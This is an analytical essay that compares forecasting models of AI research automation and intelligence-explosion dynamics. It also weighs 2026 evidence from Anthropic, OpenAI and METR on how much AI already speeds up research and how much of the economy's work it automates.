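The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published its model in December 2025. It leaves out the rest of the economy and follows AI research inside the leading company. Its milestones are decisions that the company would make rather than shares of tasks. An "automated coder" exists when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. (The group also forecasts AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Davidson's AGI.)

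A company could prefer AI alone to people alone while people were still better at some of the work. But if every task is essential, AI that can't do one of them at all produces nothing on its own. The milestones therefore require AI to do every part of the job to some extent, though not necessarily as well as a person.

To date the automated coder, the group has to estimate how much effective compute it requires. At first they used METR's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at an 80 percent success rate. A serious weakness of this method is that nobody knows whether each doubling of the time horizon will be easier than the last. Changing that assumption alone can move the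 automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to Thomas Kwa of METR.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue until it reaches what an automated coder would plausibly earn. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

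All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weak evidence, since the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

The forecasts have moved quickly. Between the model's release and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Halstead put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60 percent, down from the model's 70 percent, mostly to allow for problems the model might have missed. At the time, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

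Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them thought that date too late. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They changed their forecast after a new estimate from METR of how much AI was already speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any error would overturn the conclusion.

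The new date might be right, but such a large shift in so short a time shows how much the model depends on the present speed-up. A small change in the estimated uplift, or in how fast it is growing, affects every later step. The forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically possible. The group was unclear about this condition until it adopted it explicitly in August, so some earlier medians may not be fully comparable.

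### METR's simpler model

Kwa built a smaller model because he found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and too sensitive to time horizons. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, and he presented it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He says the work took about 15 hours and calls the inputs educated guesses. Two equations do most of the work. The first gives the speed at which software efficiency, S, improves:

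rate of improvement in S = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and C is computing power. L is divided by 1−f because people move to the tasks that AI can't do, as in the minimum effect of Davidson's formula. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and a higher β means that further improvements get harder to find at a faster rate.

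The second equation gives the automated share:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

C × S is effective compute, and E is the amount of it at which AI can automate half of AI research. The exponent v determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute. When effective compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the automated share of AI research follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out just below 100 percent.

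With Kwa's range of values for v, going from 50 to 73 percent of tasks takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes 1.5 to 4.2 orders of magnitude more, as does going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Full automation would take an infinite amount. The AI Futures Model uses a similar curve for coding but has it level off at 105 percent, so AI does reach 100 percent.

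METR's curve implies that effective compute has to grow by 4 to 11 orders of magnitude to get from 20 to 99 percent of research tasks. Davidson's best guess for getting from 20 to 100 percent is 4 orders of magnitude. METR's model still reaches 99 percent in 2032 because effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year, a fivefold gain from software multiplied by a 2.6-fold gain from computing power.

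Kwa gives late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another as the median date for AI to automate 99 percent of AI research. His model has no date for 20 percent because he assumes that AI had already automated between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026. Going from 20 to 99 percent therefore takes more than six years in his model, compared with Davidson's median of 4.3 years for going from 20 to 100 percent.

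By a rough calculation, this date depends little on AI accelerating its own development. At the midpoint of Kwa's ranges, 37.5 percent of research is automated at the start of 2026, and reaching 99 percent requires about 6.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, that would take 5.7 years, until late 2031, which is slightly earlier than Kwa's median. So in a typical simulation, AI's help does not quite make up for harder research problems and the slower growth in computing power that he expects after 2029.

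Automating tasks speeds up research by a limited amount because labour has a small exponent, α. When AI has automated 99 percent of the tasks, people can give the rest 100 times as much attention, but with Kwa's range for α this makes research only 1.6 to 5 times faster. Computing power contributes much more. Kwa still expects total research output to be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, which he considers enough to transform the world without full automation.

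Besides ruling out full automation, Kwa made two other cautious assumptions. AI's abilities cannot accelerate by themselves, whereas in the AI Futures Model they can if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. And no amount of work on one task can make up for too little on another. Less cautiously, he let labour and computing power replace each other more easily than in the AI Futures Model, so unlimited computing power would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers. He argues that this matters little because the ratio between labour and computing power changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 during the period.

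The date is most sensitive to β, the rate at which software improvements get harder, and to v. Slow automation alone delays the median to 2036 only if going from automating 50 percent of tasks to 73 percent takes more than a 37-fold increase in efficiency. A β of 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, delays it to 2034. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

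That is stronger than Kwa's evidence allows. He doubts that the model can be tested on years before 2025, because AI did little research then. The analysis also varies the inputs but keeps the same S-shaped curve, and the last few percent of tasks could easily be harder than the curve implies. The model doesn't treat research judgement, such as knowing which experiments to run, as a separate skill. If that skill lags far behind coding, 99 percent automation will come later, and if AI becomes far better at it than people, progress could be much faster than Kwa predicts.

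### All research or only AI research

Jones and Tonetti automate the production of all ideas, including those that make a tractor or a welding robot more productive. Davidson, the AI Futures Project and Kwa automate only AI research. GATE includes spending on AI research but holds all other technology constant, which Epoch says makes its growth rates too low.

A model's assumption about which research AI progress needs affects how soon an acceleration can begin. Most research depends on things that AI can't hurry, such as clinical trials, harvests and building prototypes. If progress needs ideas from every field, the slowest fields hold back the rest, and the whole process speeds up gradually. But if AI needs only better algorithms and chips to improve, a few companies can speed up their own research while everything else stays the same. Chips are an intermediate case because making them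 still requires factories.

Davidson's model leaves out other research, which suits its purpose. The *Takeoff speeds report* focuses more on what AI can do than on GDP, and in the model a new medicine or a better engine can bring AGI closer only by making the world richer, so that it buys more chips. A takeoff of about three years leaves little time for that to make a difference. It would matter a great deal over several decades, so the omission weakens Davidson's forecasts of economic growth much more than his dates for the milestones.

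The AI Futures Project's model leaves out even more, since it doesn't automate hardware research or chip production. Lifland shortens his own forecast of the later stages of takeoff to account for this and for the effects of automation in the wider economy.

### Comparing the dates

| Model | What AI or machines take over | What drives automation | Endpoint | Date or duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
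| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Cognitive tasks, in the economy and in AI research | Effective compute, with investment that surges at 6 percent | 100 percent of tasks | Economy: median 2043 |
| GATE (2025) | All labour | Effective compute, with investment that a planner optimises | 100 percent of tasks | Enough compute for most tasks by about 2045 |
| Jones and Tonetti (March 2026) | All production of goods and ideas | Machines improving faster than people | Last weak link automated | About 2060 in the fast version; 2.5 percent growth in 2075 in the slow one |
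| AI Futures Model (November 2026) | AI research | Effective compute, fitted to time horizons, uplift and revenue | Company prefers AI alone to the best people alone | 2027 |
| METR (February 2026) | AI research | Effective compute | 99 percent of tasks | Mid- to late 2032 |

The dates differ partly because the models define the thresholds differently. Jones and Tonetti's endpoint includes physical work and requires firms to have switched to machines, so AI could pass Davidson's 100 percent milestone years before reaching theirs. The dates also depend on different assumptions. GATE assumes ideal investment, and the AI Futures Project assumes the fastest feasible progress.

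Part of the difference between the two models of AI research has the same cause. Kokotajlo's automated coder speeds up coding 20-fold, which in Kwa's formula corresponds to automating 95 percent of the work. Lowering METR's endpoint from 99 to 95 percent would move its date nearly two years earlier at the pace of early 2026, to around late 2030. That is close to Lifland's April median for the automated coder, although coding is only part of AI research.

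The group's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 must rest on different assumptions about the world, namely that AI is already speeding up research considerably and will soon have good research judgement too. Definitions can't explain the date, because a superhuman AI researcher is a more demanding milestone than the automated coder.

The models also disagree about how much computing power automation requires. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reran Davidson's model with faster recent progress and an AGI requirement of about 10^32 operations instead of 10^36, which moved full automation of the economy to about 2030. The equations stayed the same, so these two inputs alone can account for more than a decade of the difference between the older and newer dates.

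Another real disagreement is how much the tasks that AI can't yet do limit output. If AI is unlimited on the automated tasks and people can move to the rest, automating half of the work multiplies output by 8 in Davidson's formula, by about 2.8 with the AI Futures Model's assumption for coding, and by 2 in METR's formula. Automating 99 percent multiplies it by a million, a thousand and a hundred, respectively, though shortages of equipment and computing power keep the actual speed-up in Davidson's model far below a million. The three formulas give similar results while AI does only a small share of the work, so early productivity data will be little help in telling which is right.

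The widest disagreement is over whether AI resembles earlier automation. In Jones and Tonetti's slow version, it does. Like the tractor or the spreadsheet, AI takes over tasks one by one, improving a few percentage points a year faster than people. In METR's model, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Effective compute doesn't measure productivity at a particular task, so its growth can't be compared directly with the 3-point gap, but a technology that moves from a few tasks to most of them within a decade would look very little like the history in Jones and Tonetti's data. Their computer-industry version allows for some of this difference, but the last weak links still take decades to automate. The AI Futures Project expects those in AI research to take about a year.

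## How close was AI to the 20 percent mark in 2026?

Nobody measured the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate in 2026, either in AI research or in the wider economy. But AI companies published much more about their own use of AI than in earlier years, and by late 2026 their figures suggested that AI could probably readily automate more than 20 percent of the work of improving AI software. It was less clear whether the share had passed 20 percent for AI research as a whole, which also includes chip design. The share had probably not reached 20 percent in the production of goods and services, although most of the data there show what people used AI for, not what it could do.

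### Anthropic's automation index

The published figure that looks most like a share of automated tasks comes from an index introduced in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which measures how much of the company's AI research its own AI performs. Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 percent of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

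"Led", the level Anthropic reported, is level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 that Epoch AI created for its catalogue of more than 60 research tasks. At level 2, a person mostly drives the task and AI speeds up parts of it. At level 3, AI does large parts under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement. In August, more than 90 percent of Anthropic's AI research was at level 3 or above, but none of the work it measured was at level 5.

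Strictly, only level 5 counts as automation under the milestone's definition, so the share would be zero. But the tasks in Epoch's catalogue are larger than those in Davidson's model. When Claude leads the work on an experiment, it may have completely taken over the programming and testing, while a person still chooses the goal and checks the result.

The index could therefore correspond to a wide range of task shares. Suppose AI accounts for 80 percent of the value of level 4 work and 40 percent of the value of level 3 work. With 26 percent of the work at level 4 and about 64 percent at level 3, AI would have automated 46 percent of the total. If the proportions were 50 and 10 percent instead, it would have automated 19 percent. Both pairs of proportions are hypothetical but consistent with what Anthropic reported.

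A scale with steps can also exaggerate the speed of change. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised them all to that level by August, so the rise from 1 to 26 percent doesn't mean that AI took over a quarter of Anthropic's research in six months.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. A model may miss the same faults when rating the work that another version of it missed when doing the work. Records are also more complete for some kinds of work than for others. A coding agent logs everything it does, but a researcher who decides in conversation to drop a project may leave only a short message. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work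 and the lack of a standard method. Epoch calls its ratings "quite subjective", and its catalogue lacks the economic weights that the milestone requires.

### Code, agents and the "research intern"

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company counts lines of code that went into production. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

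Claude's share of the code doesn't measure how much human work it has replaced. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024. An eightfold increase makes 800 lines, of which Claude writes at least 640. That is several times what the engineer used to write, so it meets the milestone's requirement that AI produce more of a task than people did before. But most of Claude's lines are additional and can't have replaced human work, because the engineer was writing only 100 lines to begin with.

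Writing code is also only part of AI research. If it accounted for 30 percent of the value of software research in 2020, automating 80 percent of it would automate 24 percent of the total. If it accounted for 20 percent, that would fall to 16 percent. Nobody has published the actual share.

The rest of the work includes choosing experiments and interpreting the results, and Anthropic's evidence on these tasks is mixed. The company took 129 moments in research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had its models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated the Mythos Preview model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. AI did far better when the goal was fixed.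 Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

OpenAI reports a similar pattern in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company claims to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

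OpenAI also measured how long its agents ran. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation, up from less than one before June. AI would have been doing about three quarters of the research if an hour of an agent's time were worth as much as an hour of a researcher's, but agents spend many hours on attempts that fail or that nobody would have paid a person to make. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch's categories, high-level planning made up only a minimal part of it. This breakdown shows what researchers delegate but not how valuable it is, since a page of planning may matter more than thousands of lines of code.

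### Converting uplift into a share of tasks

Another approach is to measure the uplift that AI gives researchers and work backwards to the share of tasks it has automated. If AI has only the minimum effect, with people moving to the remaining tasks, and f is the automated share:

uplift = 1 / (1 − f), so f = 1 − 1 / uplift

An uplift of 1.6 gives f = 1 − 1/1.6, or 37.5 percent. f is also the fraction of working time that AI saves. If a project that used to take ten weeks now takes eight, AI has saved 20 percent of the time and the uplift is 1.25. On this reading, the 20 percent milestone requires only a modest speed-up.

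But AI may do much more of the tasks it automates than people used to, and then the same uplift implies less automation. The limit is the maximum effect in Davidson's formula, 1/(1−f)^3. The table shows the automated share that each assumption implies.

| Uplift | If people only move to other tasks | If AI is also unlimited on its own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20 percent | 7 percent |
| 1.6 | 37.5 percent | 15 percent |
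| 2 | 50 percent | 21 percent |
| 4 | 75 percent | 37 percent |
| 12 | 92 percent | 56 percent |

Under either assumption, AI would be past the 20 percent mark if it doubled research labour. But both calculations assume that AI saves time only by taking over whole tasks. A programmer who accepts AI's suggestions but reads every line may work twice as fast without handing over any task completely. The formula would then give 50 percent automation, even though AI had fully automated none of the programmer's tasks.

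Other problems make the formula underestimate automation. If people can't use the time AI saves them on the remaining tasks, they get no more done. Anthropic has already reached one such limit, since Claude now produces code faster than people can review it. Computing power for experiments is another limit. With such limits, AI might be able to do far more than 20 percent of the tasks while research speeds up by much less than 1.25 times.

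Doubling the work that researchers get done doesn't double the pace of AI progress, so the automated share implied by a speed-up also depends on which of the two sped up. In METR's simpler model, a 1.5-fold speed-up in software progress would require AI to have automated between 69 and 98 percent of the tasks, whereas the formula 1 − 1/1.5 gives 33 percent.

### How large was the uplift?

The most rigorous evidence comes from a METR trial in early 2025 that randomized whether software developers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent; METR 2026), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. The formula would turn this result into a negative share of tasks, which is impossible. AI had probably done parts of the work, but checking and correcting it took more time than it saved.

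METR began a second round in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the first trial were now about 18 percent faster with AI, and new participants about 4 percent faster. METR considers these results unreliable because it had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and because it couldn't measure working time properly when developers ran several agents at once. It thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much.

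TFD's (2026) reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a 6 percent speed-up overall and 12 percent on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help substantially. The estimate for the developer who seemed to benefit most was 25 percent, the only figure close to the uplift of 1.25 that corresponds to the 20 percent mark. However, all these developers were using tools from 2025, so by the end of 2026 the results were weak evidence about the best systems available.

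Surveys give much higher numbers. In one by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. The simple conversion puts these at 23, 50 and 60 percent of tasks. But the first estimate covers roughly the period of METR's trial, in which developers thought AI made them faster but were slower with it. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR's early look at respondents' public output also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

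Estimates from inside Anthropic are higher still. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower. By autumn, staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This figure came from informal Slack polls and interviews, a weak basis for such a large number. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its framing and people's poor calibration on such questions.

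The best evidence about actual progress dates from November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on internal benchmark scores, other company data and interviews with about 15 key staff. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of benchmarks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

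Anthropic had previously found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Part of the difference may come from the choice of models, since adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to thezvi. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

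METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI. If AI accounted for just over half of the extra progress, it was speeding up progress by about 1.5 times, far less than the 4 or 12 times that staff reported for their own output. Exaggeration or bottlenecks could explain the difference. A team that writes code several times faster may still wait just as long for its experiments to finish. Anthropic told METR that AI mostly helped by assisting people instead of contributing on its own, so the speed-up doesn't directly show what share of tasks AI had automated.

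Outsiders also can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. The assessment also covers only one company, which may be ahead of others in using AI.

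### The share of AI research

The evidence is compatible with AI having automated anywhere from about 15 to 70 percent of tasks in AI software research. The low end assumes that AI sped up research labour by about 1.5 times while doing the tasks it took over far more often than people used to. The high end assumes that automating labour has only a weak effect on progress, as in METR's model. Most of the range is above 20 percent, and it includes the 32 percent that Davidson's model had projected for AI research in 2026 with Kokotajlo's inputs. The figure would be much lower if a task counted as automated only when AI did it without any supervision.

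Chip research makes the answer less certain. Davidson's spending estimates from 2023 suggest that it could be the larger part of AI research, and Anthropic and OpenAI measured none of it. If AI could automate 40 percent of software research but only 5 percent of chip research, and total pay for chip research were twice that for software research, the combined share would be (40 + 5 + 5) / 3, or about 17 percent. If AI could automate 15 percent of chip research instead, the combined share would be about 23 percent. AI research as a whole was therefore near the 20 percent mark, but it is hard to be confident which side it was on.

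The companies' figures also measure what AI has done rather than what it could do. This gap is smaller in AI research than elsewhere, but a model in use for only two months may be able to do tasks that nobody has yet reorganised around it. Apart from the problems already described, the figures are therefore more likely to understate AI's potential than to overstate it.

### Goods and services

The 20 percent milestone for the economy is about $10 trillion of work a year. AI companies' revenue is an imperfect guide to progress towards it. If AI companies charged as much as the workers they replaced, $100 billion in annual revenue would replace work that earns 0.2 percent of the world's pay. If AI cost a tenth as much as those workers, the same revenue could cover 2 percent. But much of what people spend on AI goes on writing, searching or entertainment that replaces no paid work. Revenue also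 measures only the work that customers have already given to AI.

Adoption figures have the same limitation. About 22 percent of US firms were using AI in July 2026, according to the US Census. That is close to the 20 percent milestone but measures something different, because a firm counts as an adopter even if only one department uses AI to draft emails. If AI did 5 percent of the work in every adopting firm and the adopters had average wage bills, it would be doing 1.1 percent of the economy's work.

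Data on which tasks people bring to AI come closer to the definition. *Labor market impacts of AI*, an Anthropic study by Massenkoff and McCrory, measures "observed exposure", which compares the tasks that language models could in theory help with to how people use Claude, giving more weight to automated and work-related use. Actual use was far below the theoretical potential. Even in computer and mathematical jobs, it covered only about 33 percent of tasks, although it reached 75 percent for programmers. If computer and mathematical jobs earned a tenth of all pay, covering a third of their tasks would amount to about 3 percent of the economy. Even the covered tasks may not be automated, because people may still do much of the work.

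Anthropic also estimated how much of each occupation Claude could perform, in a report from its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude. It weighted tasks by Claude's success rate and by their importance to the job. By this measure, Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry clerks and database architects. Claude was less likely to succeed at tasks that would take a person longer. The measure is closer to the milestone than adoption or revenue, because it counts what AI can do. Converting it into a share of the economy would also require weighting each occupation by its total pay and including tasks that people rarely give Claude.

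*Measuring real-world AI usage and assessing its economic implications* estimates that AI could raise labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points, which the slides place at the upper end of existing estimates. If productivity grew that much faster every year for ten years, it would end up almost 20 percent higher than otherwise, and the simple conversion would put the automated share at about 16 percent. But the figure comes from Claude's own estimates of how long tasks take, not from measured productivity, and the first METR trial shows how far such estimates can be from the truth.

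AI scores much lower on tests that give it a whole paid project. The Remote Labor Index uses the kind of projects that clients commission from freelancers, and counts one as a success only if the result meets the client's brief. AI succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in the first results reported by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. That score predates the leading systems of late 2026, so it doesn't measure their performance.

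The 2.5 percent figure, now out of date, measured the share of whole projects AI could complete, not the share of tasks it could do. Suppose a project has 20 steps and AI has an 83 percent chance of getting each one right. AI would typically do most of the steps correctly but complete the whole project only about 2.4 percent of the time. A person who fixed the mistakes might finish much sooner than without AI. But if finding the mistakes took as long as doing the project from scratch, AI would save no time. Scale AI found that AI already performed at a professional level in some creative and coding tasks but failed when a job required complicated editing or several precise steps in sequence.

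A shortage of computing power could also keep the economy below the milestone. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Over 250 working days, that is $150,000 a year. Giving 100 million office workers the same amount would cost $15 trillion, more than the $10 trillion of work that the milestone represents. Drafting a letter takes far less computation than research, so the world may still have had enough chips to automate a fifth of the economy. But a task that an AI company can afford to automate for a few thousand researchers may not be automatable everywhere.

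The evidence for goods and services therefore allows a range from about 1 percent of tasks to the mid-teens. The low end reflects how little work firms had handed over to AI, and the high end depends on optimistic estimates of the time that AI could save. No measurement so far implies a share above 20 percent, but one is still possible, because firms might be able to automate much more within a year if they made it a priority, and hardly any have tried. With its default inputs, Epoch's public version of the Full Takeoff Model doesn't reach 1 percent of cognitive tasks until about 2029, so AI was probably ahead of that simulation.

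### A measurement that would settle it

To settle the question, researchers would need a list of tasks with the pay people earned from each in 2020. They could then give a random sample of these tasks to the best available AI, with the tools and records it would have after a year of reorganisation, and have experts compare the results with human work without knowing which was which. They would also have to record how much computing power the AI used, to check whether the world had enough to replace everyone doing each task.

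This is feasible for AI research, where Epoch's catalogue already lists tasks. Companies would have to add how their staff divide their time and how much they are paid, and chip designers would also have to take part. The sample should include slow decisions, such as which line of research to fund, even though it could take months to find out whether AI had chosen well. Doing the same for the whole economy would take far more work, but a sample of several hundred tasks would be enough to tell 5 percent from 20 percent.

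A separate experiment could measure uplift. Developers in METR's trials either used AI or went without it, but by 2026 few researchers at an AI company would agree to months without it. A company could instead randomly assign teams to the newest model or one from six months earlier, then compare how quickly they reached the same research goals. This would show how much each new model adds and help separate AI's contribution from other causes of faster progress.

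Such measurements depend on the companies' cooperation. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that there isn't enough evidence to measure how much of AI research is automated, and that the public depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators to verify the figures it publishes, including its automation index. The evaluators could make the index much more useful by having people rate a random sample of the same work and by weighting each task by its value.

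## What does the research lead imply for an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is AI progress that speeds itself up because better AI does more of the research behind the next generation. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI research crosses the automation thresholds before the rest of the economy does, so an explosion could begin while most other work had changed little. Whether it would begin depends mainly on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much research can speed up without more chips.

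The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design even better machines, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show why it might not. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress could slow down even after AI replaces every human researcher. They call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with a fixed number of people and chips, and they reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. AI companies are adding staff and chips so quickly that progress could accelerate for years without being self-sustaining.

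### The head start

In Davidson's example, AI may already have automated 40 percent of AI research by the time it can readily automate 20 percent of the economy's tasks. By his formula for partial automation, AI then multiplies the research done each year by between 1.7 and 4.6. If AI had automated only 20 percent of research, the range would be 1.25 to 1.95. The lead therefore makes research between a third faster and more than twice as fast when the economy's takeoff starts.

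In the early stages, AI adds less to progress than growing human investment does. The table shows the annual growth rates that determine the thresholds described earlier, at which AI begins to add more than human investment. The rates come from the simple formula without bottlenecks in the *Takeoff speeds report*, where f is the share of tasks that AI has automated. AI adds less to chip research than to software research because equipment accounts for 30 percent of the input to chip research.

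| | Growth from human investment | Growth from AI | AI contributes more above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 25 percent | f × 100 percent | 25 percent of tasks |
| Chip research | 17 percent | f × 70 percent | about 25 percent |
| Spending on chips | 22 percent | f × 50 percent | about 45 percent |

In the 40 and 20 percent example, AI is already the main source of growth in research effort, but the economy is less than halfway to the point where AI is also the main source of growth in spending on chips. Early acceleration would therefore come more from better algorithms and chip designs than from a richer world buying more chips.

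Bottlenecks raise these thresholds, and the report suggests about 35 percent as a more realistic figure for software. The thresholds also depend on how fast companies hire. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch's estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If AI labour grew 12-fold a year, in line with recent effective compute, the same comparison would put the software threshold between 28 and 44 percent. Both AI labour and the human effort it has to overtake would then be growing much faster than Davidson assumed.

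### When software progress runs away

Suppose AI does all software research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Progress keeps accelerating only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the problems get harder.

A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* shows where the threshold lies by following two doublings of cumulative research. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers start with 1,000 researcher-years of past work. After a year, they have doubled the total to 2,000. Software efficiency has doubled r times, by the definition of software returns (r), so the same chips can now run 1,000 × 2^r researchers. The next doubling takes another 2,000 researcher-years.

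If r is 1, there are now 2,000 researchers, and the second doubling also takes a year. If r is 1.25, there are about 2,380 researchers, and it takes ten months. If r is 0.8, there are about 1,740, and it takes nearly 14 months. Progress therefore keeps speeding up if r is above 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1.

In this example, new researchers join only at the end of each doubling. If they join continuously, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the effect if the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

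| Software returns (r) | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times | 6 months |
| 2.5 | 0.66 times | 3 months |
| 5 | 0.57 times | 2 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Even when r is 0.8 and progress is slowing down, ten doublings take only about two years, so the length of the first doubling can matter as much as whether r exceeds 1. Whatever the value of r, each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before. The acceleration is therefore gradual by Christiano's test of successive doubling times, although it could all happen within a few months.

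The report roughly estimates how long AI researchers would take to double software efficiency for the first time. It starts from 20,000 good researchers doubling efficiency every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. It assumes that the next doubling will be 100 times harder by the time of AGI, and so require 4 million researcher-years. A hundred million AI researchers would finish that in about two weeks, although the report gives about a month. The factor of 100 is a guess, and the calculation assumes that research needs only labour.

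Chip research passes the corresponding test more easily. Its returns are about 5, and multiplying that by the 70 percent of the work that AI can take over gives 3.5. But factories have to make the new chips before anyone can use them, so a runaway in chip design would be much slower than one in software. Chip design and software could also produce a runaway together even if neither could alone.

### Estimates of software returns

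The *Takeoff speeds report* bases its estimate of r on image recognition, where software efficiency was growing by 52 percent a year and research spending by about 20 percent. That gives an r of about 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25 because researchers get quick feedback on image recognition but can't practise training AGI, and because people tend to measure the areas that are improving fastest. His simulations used values from 0.8 to 5.

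The best guess is therefore only slightly above the threshold, and it depends on a shaky estimate of spending. Spending in another area of AI was growing by 42 percent a year. Using that figure instead would have given an r of about 1.2 before the halving and 0.6 after it.

More recent data leave r just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. They take both to be tripling each year, which gives an r of exactly 1. The other estimates of software progress they list would give very different answers:

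| Estimated annual gain in software efficiency | Implied r, if research input triples each year |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training of small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 |
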